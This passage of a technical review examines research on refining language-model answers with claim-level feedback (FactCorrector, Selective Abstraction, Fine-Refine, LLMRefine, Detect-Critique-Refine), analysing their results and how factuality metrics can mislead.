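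A model may fail to correct its answer even when the feedback is good. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received feedback from a model with access to nearly complete correct answers, but their accuracy still levelled off below what they should have reached. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to use the feedback, not because the feedback was faulty.

So the first half of step 4 mostly holds for strong models, provided the feedback contains the correction or the evidence for it. Few of these experiments measured whether a model keeps the true claims when it rewrites a long answer.

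### FactCorrector and its audit of claims

*FactCorrector* describes a system that rewrites whole answers, and it includes a rare count of what happened to the individual claims. The system works in five steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone.
2. The system searches Google for each claim and keeps the top three results.
3. Another model judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how the passages relate to one another.
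4. The system combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true.
5. A reviser writes a new answer from the original, the flagged claims and the evidence about them.

Step 4 uses a graphical model, a way of calculating with many uncertain statements that bear on each other. Every claim and passage is a variable that can be true or false. A function $f_j$ scores how well each combination of values fits one judgment or prior belief, and the probability of a complete assignment $\mathbf{x}$ is

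$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding up the assignments in which a claim is true gives the probability of that claim. Claims start at 0.5 and passages from reliable sources at, for example, 0.99. A claim that ends above 0.5 counts as true and one below as false. A claim with no relevant evidence stays at exactly 0.5 and counts as unverified.

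For each false claim, the reviser gets all the passages connected to it, including any that support it. The reviser is prompted to rely on the passages rather than its own knowledge and to remove unverified claims that the passages cannot settle. The system then checks the new answer, keeps it only if factual precision has risen, and repeats the process until precision reaches a target or stops improving.

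The paper compares this system with four others. CRITIC searches for evidence and revises in a loop. RAC also splits the answer into claims, but corrects each claim using only the search results for that claim. Of the two simpler baselines, one rewrites the answer from the model's memory and the other from passages found for the whole question. The table gives results with Llama 3.3 70B on 200 explanations, half written by Reddit users and half deliberately false, and on 200 answers to history questions.

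| Method | Explanations: precision | Explanations: claims per answer | History: precision | History: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.78 | 11 | 0.89 | 21 |
| CRITIC | 0.90 | 12 | 0.87 | 15 |
| RAC | 0.91 | 12 | 0.92 | 16 |
| From memory | 0.95 | 13 | 0.89 | 23 |
| From passages for the question | 0.96 | 18 | 0.89 | 21 |
| *FactCorrector* | 0.97 | 19 | 0.92 | 20 |

On the explanations, FactCorrector had the highest precision, but rewriting from memory without labels came close. Labels and evidence mattered more for biographies, where precision rose from 0.65 to 0.91 with FactCorrector but only to 0.76 with rewriting from memory. Rewriting with the passages for the question did slightly better than FactCorrector on biographies, at 0.93.

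The paper's tests only partly support its claim of a statistically significant advantage over all the baselines. Across three datasets and four models, the gain in precision over the question-passage baseline was significant at the 5% level in 3 of 12 comparisons, and the gain over RAC in 4 of 12. The same kind of verifier both guided the corrections and graded them, which favours a system that follows its verdicts.

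The rise in precision also comes partly from new material. The average explanation grew from 11 claims to 19. If the reviser had fixed nothing and added eight supported claims, precision would still have risen from 0.78 to about 0.87.

People audited the corrections of 30 answers, which had an average of 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones.

| Incorrect claims | Share | Correct claims | Share |
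|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Not corrected, or wrongly corrected | 26.4% | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Overcorrected | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

At these rates, a rewrite of the Curie answer would fix about 1.3 of the two false claims and keep 3.7 of the six true ones. It would lose 1.7 true claims completely, more than the errors it would fix. With only 30 answers, both main figures have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way.

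Annotators marked a correct claim as "not preserved" if its factual content was missing from the new answer. The label therefore covers both claims that the reviser dropped and claims that it changed into something false. Some losses may be harmless, since annotators rated only 72.4% of the correct claims as fully relevant to the question, but the paper does not report how relevant the lost claims were. The group of incorrect claims also included unverified ones, which the system is supposed to remove.

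One published example is an answer about what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarised. The original answer has three sentences and wrongly concludes that no rainbow would form. The corrected answer has ten sentences, mostly about how raindrops polarise light, but it omits the original's statement that polarised light oscillates in one direction.

The prompt is a likely cause of such losses. It lists only the false and unverified claims, so it doesn't show the reviser which claims the evidence supported. It also contains the instruction "do not copy the ORIGINAL ANSWER". To follow it, the reviser has to rephrase every true claim it keeps, and nothing in the prompt forbids leaving one out. Nobody has tested whether a different prompt would preserve more true claims.

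A separate test used 100 single true claims, each with one supporting and one misleading passage. The correct response was to change nothing. As scored by a judging model, the system kept the meaning in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on which of the four main models it used. The range was 73% to 89% for RAC and 17% to 37% for rewriting from memory.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

Goren and colleagues propose Selective Abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with the most specific version that the model is confident about. The model splits its own answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. For any claim below a threshold $\theta$, it writes a series of vaguer versions $a^{(0)}, a^{(1)}, \dots$, where $a^{(0)}$ is the original and the last version is empty. If $\kappa$ is the model's confidence in a version, the system selects version

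$$j^* = \min\{j : \kappa(a^{(j)}) > \theta\}.$$

Finally, the model joins the selected claims into a new text.

To illustrate with invented percentages, the model might rate "Curie died in 1944" at 40%, "Curie died in the 1940s" at 55% and "Curie died in the first half of the twentieth century" at 97%. With a threshold of 85%, it would choose the last. Like other checks that rely on the model's own confidence, this one would not remove errors the model is confident about.

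To measure what vagueness costs, the researchers estimate how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all people and $\mathcal{E}_c$ the set of people who fit claim $c$, the information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore contains 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Changing "London" to "England" keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

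Coverage is the information in the revised answer divided by that in the original, and risk is the share of the revised answer's claims that a Wikipedia search fails to support. Raising the threshold lowers both. The researchers summarise this trade-off by the area under the curve of risk against coverage, where smaller is better. Across five models, making doubtful claims vaguer gave a smaller area than deleting them, by 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. It also gave a smaller area than letting the model reword each doubtful claim freely, by 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact.

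They also compared their method with a prompt that asked the model to revise its whole answer by removing or softening uncertain claims. At equal coverage, the claim-by-claim method's risk was 11 percentage points lower on biographies and 4.5 points lower on LongFact. This supports handling claims separately, though the method also differs from the prompt in other ways, such as its explicit confidence ratings.

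A vaguer answer can be less useful even if it is more reliable. Somebody who asked when Curie died, for example, would learn little from "the first half of the twentieth century". Even so, human and model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, but the strength of the preference varied between models.

### How the fact score can mislead

The fact score counts only the claims in the revised answer that the verifier can check, so it does not show what the reviser removed. The table shows five revisions of the Curie answer. The uncheckable claims might be that Irène's prize delighted the family and that Curie died at peace.

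| Revision | Supported | Refuted | Uncheckable | Fact score | F1@8 | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 of 6 |
| Correct both false claims | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Delete both false claims | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 6 of 6 |
| Keep only Curie's birthplace | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1 of 6 |
| Replace the false claims with uncheckable ones | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 6 of 6 |
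| Fix nothing and add eight true claims | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 6 of 6 |

Four very different revisions get a perfect fact score. Factual precision, which divides by all claims, exposes the uncheckable replacements but still gives full marks to an answer with a single true claim. *FactCorrector* also reports F1@K, which combines precision $P$ with the number of supported claims $S$, measured against a target $K$:

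$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

With a target of eight claims, this measure heavily penalises the one-claim answer. However, it gives a higher score for adding eight true claims and keeping both errors than for deleting both errors.

For the Curie answer, the audit figures imply that a real reviser would leave about five true claims, counting the corrected ones, and 0.5 false ones. If the reviser drops the true claims that it loses, the fact score rises from 0.75 to about 0.90, even though the number of true claims falls from six to five. The FactCorrector loop would accept this rewrite because it checks only that precision has risen.

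An evaluation of a reviser therefore needs several more numbers:

- the correction rate, or the share of false claims that the reviser replaced with true ones
- the preservation rate, or the share of originally true claims that survived
- the number of false claims in the new answer, including any that the reviser introduced
- the number of supported claims in the new answer

Revising an answer also requires checking whether the new version still addresses the question and reads well, since Chen and colleagues' system made dialogue more accurate but lowered its quality.

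A model that compares two whole answers cannot replace these counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the planted error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but in only 54.6% when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had written them. In real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. These two figures are less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human judgment in real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

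## Fine-Refine: the method and its results

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues published Fine-Refine, a system based on the five-step argument. Their comparison of it with Self-Refine on the same dialogues is directly relevant to step 5.

### One round of refinement

In Fine-Refine, one small language model drafts a reply to the last message in a dialogue, checks it and rewrites it. Each round has five steps:

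1. The model splits the reply into claims.
2. For each claim, a search program finds the four Wikipedia passages that best match the claim and the dialogue together.
3. The model reads the passages and the dialogue, reasons step by step, and labels the claim "Supports", "Refutes" or "Not Enough Information".
4. GPT-2, an older language model, supplies a fluency score for each claim.
5. The first model rewrites the reply, using a list of the claims with their labels and fluency scores.

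If $U$ is the dialogue, $y_l$ the reply after $l$ rewrites, and $t_i$, $f_i$ and $e_i$ a claim, its label and its fluency score, the feedback and the next reply are

$$S_l = \{(t_1, f_1, e_1), \dots, (t_n, f_n, e_n)\}$$
$$y_{l+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \| U \| y_l \| S_l).$$

The main experiments use three rounds. Unlike FactCorrector, Fine-Refine doesn't test whether a rewrite improves the answer, so a bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round, and nothing checks the last rewrite.

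The feedback $S_l$ contains neither the Wikipedia passages nor the verifier's reasoning. Chen and colleagues left out the reasoning because it would make the prompt much longer and add noisy statements. Without the passages, the reviser has to recall the right fact itself or drop the claim.

In the paper's main illustration, a user asks how many of the teams in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano, a Brazilian football championship, the model can name. The draft gives the number of teams as 16 and names Bahia, Cuiabá Esporte Clube and Esporte Clube Bahia. The rewrite removes Cuiabá, a club from another state, and the second mention of Bahia. It adds no other club, so it names only one team. It also keeps the figure of 16, although there were 12 teams.

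### The fluency score

Chen and colleagues added the fluency score to stop factual edits from making replies harder to read. It starts from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If $q_i$ is the perplexity of claim $i$ and $Q$ the set of perplexities for all the claims in the reply, the score is

$$e_i = 1 - \frac{q_i - \min(Q)}{\max(Q) - \min(Q) + \epsilon},$$

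where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

For the claim with the highest perplexity, the fraction is almost 1, so the score is about 0 however fluent the claim is. Perplexities of 20, 21 and 22 give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do perplexities of 20, 110 and 200. A reply with only one claim always gets 1, even if the claim is barely readable. Rewriting the lowest-scoring claim can't solve this, because another claim then gets the 0.

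The score also applies to the claims produced by the splitting step, not to the sentences in the reply, and that step can turn a fluent sentence into a clumsy claim.

### The decan dialogue

In one published dialogue that shows a whole round, the user asks about "the decan", and the reply describes the decans as 36 groups of stars used in ancient Egyptian astronomy. The user then asks how many signs there are, and Qwen3-8B drafts the answer "There are 36 signs in the decan, each representing a group of stars." Fine-Refine splits this answer into two claims.

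| Claim | Label | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker B says there are 36 signs in the decan | False | 0 |
| Speaker B says each sign represents a group of stars | True | 1 |

With two claims, the fluency scores were almost certain to be 0 and 1. The fact score is 0.5, and it rises to 1 after the model rewrites the answer as "There are 36 decans, each representing a group of stars".

The number 36 was already correct. The rewrite corrects a term, since there are 36 decans, not 36 signs within one decan. The second claim contains the same mistake about signs, but the verifier accepted it. The fact score therefore doubled because of a change many users would consider a matter of wording.

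The rewrite also did worse on conversational quality. A judging model's ratings fell from 2.99 to 2.04 for how well the reply continues the conversation and from 2.56 to 2.02 for naturalness. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of naturalness to the removal of the false part. Another possible reason is that the new reply no longer uses the user's word, "signs".

### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used 1,111 test turns from HybriDialogue, a set of information-seeking conversations, and 1,973 from OpendialKG, which covers recommendations for films and books as well as small talk about sport and music.

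The fact score comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B splits each reply into claims and checks them against Wikipedia and the dialogue itself. Opinions count as uncheckable. The grader was probably the same for Fine-Refine, because Fine-Refine's results for one comparison system, G-Retriever, are identical to those in the 2025 paper.

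The table gives the fact score and the share of claims that the grader could not check, both as percentages, after three rounds of refinement.

| Dataset and model | Fact score: draft | Fact score: Self-Refine | Fact score: Fine-Refine | Uncheckable: draft | Uncheckable: Self-Refine | Uncheckable: Fine-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybriDialogue, Mistral | 77.41 | 79.65 | 80.62 | 50.28 | 63.10 | 45.97 |
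| HybriDialogue, Llama | 79.74 | 81.73 | 85.89 | 50.56 | 61.18 | 41.62 |
| HybriDialogue, Qwen | 73.22 | 75.66 | 80.85 | 54.26 | 61.99 | 48.37 |
| OpendialKG, Mistral | 86.79 | 77.12 | 86.81 | 49.60 | 59.20 | 46.52 |
| OpendialKG, Llama | 85.00 | 88.83 | 88.84 | 46.27 | 48.91 | 36.51 |
| OpendialKG, Qwen | 84.16 | 85.14 | 87.91 | 59.36 | 60.65 | 56.99 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.63 points is the difference in score between Qwen's drafts and its refined replies on HybriDialogue. Fine-Refine beat Self-Refine by 5.19 points in that case. Its lead over Self-Refine ranges from 0.01 to 9.69 points across all six comparisons and averages 3.8. The largest lead is misleading because Self-Refine lowered Mistral's score on OpendialKG by 9.67 points, while Fine-Refine raised it by only 0.02.

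The paper gives no margins of error. If replies average eight claims, half of them checkable, and the claims are independent, the margin of error for a difference between two methods is roughly 1.6 points on HybriDialogue and 1 point on OpendialKG. With those margins, four of the six gains over Self-Refine are probably real, and the other two, 0.01 and 0.97, could be due to chance. Errors cluster within replies, so the true margins are probably wider.

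Fine-Refine also scored higher than G-Retriever and Self-RAG, two systems that search for information while answering. But both use Llama-2-7B, an older model. On OpendialKG, Mistral's unrefined drafts already scored higher than either system, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of refinement.

### More supported claims, but few errors removed

Fine-Refine lowered the share of uncheckable claims in every case, by 2.4 to 9.8 points. Self-Refine raised it in every case, by 1.3 to 12.8 points. These changes matter because the fact score ignores uncheckable claims. If $F$ is the fact score and $u$ the uncheckable share, the shares of all claims that the grader found supported and refuted are approximately

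$$F(1-u) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-F)(1-u).$$

The next table applies this to the published averages.

| Dataset and model | Supported: draft | Supported: Self-Refine | Supported: Fine-Refine | Refuted: draft | Refuted: Self-Refine | Refuted: Fine-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybriDialogue, Mistral | 38.5% | 29.4% | 43.6% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| HybriDialogue, Llama | 39.4% | 31.7% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
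| HybriDialogue, Qwen | 33.5% | 28.8% | 41.7% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| OpendialKG, Mistral | 43.7% | 31.5% | 46.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| OpendialKG, Llama | 45.7% | 45.4% | 56.4% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| OpendialKG, Qwen | 34.2% | 33.5% | 37.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

Fine-Refine's higher fact scores come mostly from a larger share of supported claims. Fine-Refine never cut the refuted share by more than about 2.4 points, and Self-Refine's refuted share was smaller in four of the six cases. Self-Refine's replies contained fewer checkable claims of either kind, perhaps because its feedback also covers conversational qualities such as coherence and so encourages opinions and pleasantries.

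These figures are shares, and the paper does not report how many claims the replies contained before and after refinement. Fine-Refine could have raised the supported share by adding true claims or by deleting uncheckable ones.

The modest effect on false claims is less surprising given how weak the verifiers are. In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two of the same models on 500 human-labelled claims from each dataset. With step-by-step prompts, Mistral-7B labelled 62.8% of the HybriDialogue claims and 72.0% of the OpendialKG claims correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B labelled 70.4% and 71.6% correctly. Just over half the claims were uncheckable, so a verifier that always answered "Not Enough Information" would have scored about 52%.

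The published averages are also enough to work out how many false claims each model caught.

| Verifier | False claims caught, HybriDialogue | False claims caught, OpendialKG |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22 of 55 | 23 of 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 55 | 3 of 42 |

Llama-3.1-8B missed nearly all the false claims, yet as part of Fine-Refine it gained 6.15 points on HybriDialogue, more than Mistral. The prompts and passages may have differed between the two papers, so it could have caught a larger share of false claims in Fine-Refine. Still, a gain of that size is hard to explain by step 4 of the argument, in which the reviser fixes the false claims that the verifier flagged. More likely, the reviser removed the many claims labeled "Not Enough Information" or replaced them with checkable ones. That would still be a benefit of claim-level feedback, but it wouldn't show that the system can locate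 and correct errors.

### Did the level of the feedback cause the gain?

The original Self-Refine has no access to outside evidence, so Chen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adding a factuality judgment from the same verifier and retrieved passages. They also allowed the same number of rounds. This supports their interpretation, because access to Wikipedia can't alone explain why Fine-Refine did better.

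The amount of evidence may still have differed. Fine-Refine retrieves four passages for each of about eight claims, or roughly 33 per reply. The paper does not make clear whether the Self-Refine verifier received only four passages for the whole reply. If so, it had much less evidence. Akhter and colleagues found that splitting helped only when each claim had its own evidence, so the extra passages could matter as much as the separate labels.

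Targeted evidence can help even when an answer is too short to split into claims. *CounterRefine* (2026) describes a system that uses a draft answer to guide a further search, and tests it on the short-answer questions of SimpleQA. Compared with a system that searched only before answering, it raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. These gains are similar to many of Fine-Refine's.

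Fine-Refine's ablation experiment, which removes parts of the system, comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback's level. The table gives fact scores after one round with different kinds of feedback.

| Dataset and model | Draft | Claim fluency only | Response only | Claim labels only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybriDialogue, Mistral | 77.41 | 76.75 | 77.87 | 79.08 | 78.99 |
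| HybriDialogue, Llama | 79.74 | 81.78 | 81.28 | 83.40 | 83.21 |
| HybriDialogue, Qwen | 73.22 | 74.34 | 74.36 | 79.42 | 79.39 |
| OpendialKG, Mistral | 86.79 | 86.77 | 85.77 | 86.90 | 86.31 |
| OpendialKG, Llama | 85.00 | 86.49 | 85.33 | 87.76 | 87.53 |
| OpendialKG, Qwen | 84.16 | 84.62 | 84.40 | 86.84 | 87.36 |

Feedback with claim labels scored higher than response-only feedback in all six cases, by 1.1 to 5.1 points. These gains are not strong support for claim-level feedback, because the paper does not make clear whether both versions used the same evidence. It contrasts response-only feedback with "variants that incorporate factual verification", which suggests that the response-only version had no factual check.

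The scores also suggest that the response-only feedback was not based on Wikipedia. It did worse than fluency scores alone in four of the six cases, although fluency scores contain no information about truth. A verdict based on Wikipedia should have done better, unless a single verdict on a whole reply is nearly useless to these small models. That explanation would support step 2 of the argument, but if the feedback did not use Wikipedia, the ablation would be a comparison of checking with not checking.

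A cleaner experiment would run the same searches and checks for every claim, then give one reviser the separate labels and another only the fact score. Any difference between their revisions would then come from how detailed the feedback was.

The ablation also gives little reason to keep the fluency score. Removing it left the fact score the same or slightly higher in five of the six cases. Including it raised the naturalness rating by at most 0.06 points, and not at all for Qwen.

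The Self-Refine baseline also seems to be faulty. With Qwen on HybriDialogue, its replies averaged 1.04 for both context and naturalness after the first round, then 2.85 and 2.87 after the second. The published averages fit a scale from 1 to 3, so almost every first-round reply must have received the lowest rating. The pattern is the same on OpendialKG, where the context rating rose from 1.25 after the first round to 2.93 after the second. The system may have saved the wrong text, such as the model's criticism instead of its new reply.

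If the second round started from those faulty replies, Self-Refine had fewer useful rounds than Fine-Refine. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference for Qwen, because a single round of Fine-Refine outscored three rounds of Self-Refine by 3.7 points on HybriDialogue and 2.2 points on OpendialKG. The paper gives results by round only for Qwen, so readers cannot check whether the other two models had the same problem.

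### Conversational quality

Chen and colleagues had another language model, Gemma3-27B, rate the replies on two of the qualities defined in *USR* (2020), an earlier paper on evaluating dialogue. A reply "maintains context" if it validly continues the conversation, and it is "natural" if a person could plausibly say it. They chose Gemma after comparing three models' ratings with human ratings of other dialogues. On two datasets, Gemma's ratings for context had correlations of 0.55 and 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 between people. For naturalness, its correlations were 0.33 and 0.47, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 between people.

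Fine-Refine lowered the context and naturalness ratings for every model and dataset. Context ratings fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.07 points, and naturalness ratings fell by 0.02 to 0.29 points. The paper gives the example of Mistral's naturalness rating on HybriDialogue, which fell from 2.948 to 2.775 (5.9%). The largest drop was in Mistral's naturalness rating on OpendialKG, from 2.914 to 2.627 (9.8%). This was also the only case where the fact score barely changed.

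Chen and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable because false statements can mislead users. That seems reasonable for Qwen on OpendialKG, which gained 3.75 points of fact score with almost no loss of quality, but it is harder to defend for Mistral on the same dataset. Self-Refine also lowered naturalness in every case, by a similar amount overall, so the loss may come more from repeated rewriting than from claim-level feedback.

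### A grader that resembles the system

Fine-Refine and its grader both split a reply into claims, look for support in Wikipedia and the dialogue, and apply the same three labels. The grader is a larger model with a different search method, which reduces the overlap, but both can still judge replies by a standard that users would not use.

In one example, *FineDialFact* labels the claim that the Stade de France has a capacity of 80,000 as "Refutes". Wikipedia gives 80,698. Under that standard, a rewrite can raise the fact score by replacing a sensible round number with an exact one.

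The grader agreed with people reasonably well, on 78% of a sample of 100 from each dataset, with kappas of 0.65 and 0.67. But nobody graded Fine-Refine's final replies by hand for truth or quality, or counted how many true claims remained after the rewrites.

In the 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues found that the two systems with the highest fact scores on OpendialKG, 84.79 and 87.73, also had the lowest human ratings for informativeness, at 0.71 and 0.60 out of 2. The other ten systems that people rated scored between 1.09 and 1.65. A system can therefore get a high fact score on this dataset while telling the user very little. The Fine-Refine experiments include no measure of informativeness.

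### Cost and replication

Fine-Refine searches for evidence on every claim and checks it again in each round. With 8.22 claims per reply, a round takes about 10 calls to the language model, including those for splitting the reply into claims and rewriting it. Three rounds take about 31 calls and 99 retrieved passages if the number of claims stays the same. The original Self-Refine takes six calls for three rounds, though the version in this experiment also had to judge factuality.

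For Qwen, the first round produced 81% of the total gain on HybriDialogue and 85% on OpendialKG. Stopping there would save about two-thirds of the computation and slightly reduce the loss of quality. Checking only the claims that changed would also reduce computation, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

No independent group seems to have replicated Fine-Refine or published a reply to it. Evidence from a different task, literary translation, is mixed. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) reports that translations improved most when models refined them segment by segment, but that a general instruction to improve the text worked better than prompts about specific errors.

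## Other experiments comparing coarse and detailed feedback

Fine-Refine's ablation doesn't show whether claim labels helped because they were detailed or because they added evidence. TIGER's ablation has a similar problem, since separating the lists also changed what information the critic received. *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of detail by giving the model the results of a single check at different levels of detail, though mainly for translations rather than factual answers.

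### One check, reported in more or less detail

Xu and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that newer models have long surpassed, on Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translation, the ambiguous questions in ASQA, and summarisation. They also trained a copy of the model on errors that people had marked, to list the location, type and severity of each error in a text. PaLM 2 then revised its own output using one of several prompts that differed in a single sentence.

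The paper illustrates this with a Chinese sentence about waiting an hour and a half for a meal. PaLM 2 had translated it as "A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half."

| Feedback | What the prompt adds to "Please improve your translation" |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Score | The translation's quality is 80 out of 100 |
| Pass/fail | The translation contains errors |
| Located error | "A meal had been waiting" is a major mistranslation |

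The score comes from the same list of errors as the located feedback. The researchers deducted five points for each major error and one for each minor error, up to 25 points in total, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. The reviser therefore receives the results of the same check at three levels of detail.

The next table covers only the outputs in which the error finder flagged an error. The translation scores come from MetricX, an automatic measure of quality. The other scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text. Higher is better for both.

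| Task | Flagged outputs | Original | No feedback | Score | Pass/fail | Located errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 407 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 329 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| English to German, 2022 | 465 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| English to German, 2023 | 334 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| ASQA answers | 937 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 26.1 |
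| Summaries | 166 | 25.2 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 28.1 |

Feedback that located the errors gave the best result on all six test sets. For translations, it beat pass/fail feedback by 0.4 to 1.2 points. On the Chinese texts, a score or a pass/fail verdict did no better than simply asking for a better translation, as step 2 of the argument predicts.

The lead on ASQA is much larger, at 4.5 points, but harder to interpret. In the published example, the feedback quotes whole sentences from the source passage that the answer had left out. A reviser can copy those sentences into the answer, and matching words raise the ROUGE-L score. The errors listed in that example are omissions, irrelevant remarks and a repetition, not false claims.

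Bilingual annotators also compared revisions of the 465 flagged German translations. They preferred the revision made with feedback that located the errors in 34% of cases and the one made with pass/fail feedback in 18%. When the alternative was a revision made with a score, they preferred the revision made with located errors in 33% of cases and the alternative in 27%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

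The error finder was not very accurate. On news texts, only 28% to 30% of the characters it marked belonged to errors that people had marked, and it found only 21% to 31% of the characters in those errors. This is a strict test, because a mark that is one word too long counts partly as a mistake. Yet when Xu and colleagues replaced its feedback with errors marked by people, the translations improved by only another 0.2 to 0.3 points. Either a rough location is enough for translation, or the reviser couldn't use a better one.

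The meal example suggests that the reviser was part of the problem. PaLM 2 had feedback identifying the wrong words, but its first attempt repeated the sentence unchanged and the next three were also wrong. Only the fifth attempt, "A meal took an hour and a half to arrive", was right.

A system that makes several attempts needs a rule for which ones to keep. Fine-Refine keeps every rewrite, and FactCorrector keeps one only if it scores better. Xu and colleagues tested both rules against simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse draft early on so that the search doesn't get stuck. If $s(y)$ is the score of the current draft and $s(c)$ that of the new one, the chance of accepting the new draft is

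$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{\frac{s(c)-s(y)}{nT}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is a constant and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls by 10% each round. The rule always accepts a better draft and accepts a worse one less and less often. After five rounds, it scored highest on all six test sets, beating the next best rule by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

The researchers repeated the main comparison with Mixtral, an open model that is also old now. Feedback that located the errors again gave the best results in both translation directions, scoring 0.8 points higher than pass/fail feedback on the scale used above.

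### Location, reason and fix

A critique can include an error's location, an explanation of why it is wrong and a correction. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested how much the explanation helps when the location is already given. The task was to make summaries agree with a source document, which both the critic and the reviser could read. The test data were 267 short interview summaries from an existing test set, TofuEval, and 272 longer summaries that Llama-2-7B had written for texts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

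One experiment compared two trained critics, one that only quoted the wrong words and another that also gave a reason and suggested a fix. Llama-3-8B then revised the summaries, and GPT-4 rated how well each summary agreed with its document, from 1 to 5. On the interviews, the average rating rose by 0.19 with the quoted words alone and by 0.39 with the full critique. On UltraChat, the gains were 0.04 and 0.19. Both critics pointed to errors within a sentence, so most of the difference probably comes from the reason and the fix.

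For the Curie answer, this is the difference between "'1944' is wrong" and "'1944' is wrong, because the biography says she died in 1934". The second comment gives the reviser the answer. In translation, the location of the error matters more, because the reviser can work out the right wording from the original sentence. When Xu and colleagues had PaLM 2 revise other systems' Chinese-to-English translations, telling it where the errors were raised the MetricX score by 0.7 points compared with only saying that there were errors. Labels for error type and severity added a little more.

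### What a separate detector contributes

The main experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues is often relevant to arguments about detail, but it mostly tests something else. Their method, called Detect, Critique, Refine, has three steps:

1. The fact-checking model MiniCheck checks each sentence of the summary against the document.
2. A critic explains what is wrong with each flagged sentence and proposes a fix.
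3. A reviser edits the summary, with instructions to change as little as possible.

They compared it with three simpler methods. In one, the reviser got only a general request to fix any inconsistencies. In another, the critic commented on every sentence without help from a detector. In the third, MiniCheck chose the summaries to revise, but the reviser again got only a general request. The table gives the average gain in GPT-4's five-point rating.

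| Summaries and models | General request | Critique of every sentence | Detector, general request | Detector and critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, Llama 2 7B | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Interviews, Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Interviews, GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| UltraChat, Llama 2 7B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| UltraChat, Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
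| UltraChat, GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The full method did far better than the baseline that critiques every sentence when fine-tuned Llama models revised the interview summaries. But both methods give feedback sentence by sentence, so this is evidence that the detector helps, not that finer feedback does. Training had also failed for the baseline, whose Llama critics output "no error" for 99% of the sentences in which people had found an error.

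GPT-4 did not have this difficulty, and adding the detector made little difference to its results on the interviews and seems to have hurt them slightly on UltraChat. Without the detector, GPT-4 named the same error as the human annotators in 76% of the faulty interview sentences. With it, the figure fell to 61%, because MiniCheck passed some faulty sentences and GPT-4 never got to criticise them. MiniCheck caught 64% of the faulty sentences, and 54% of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

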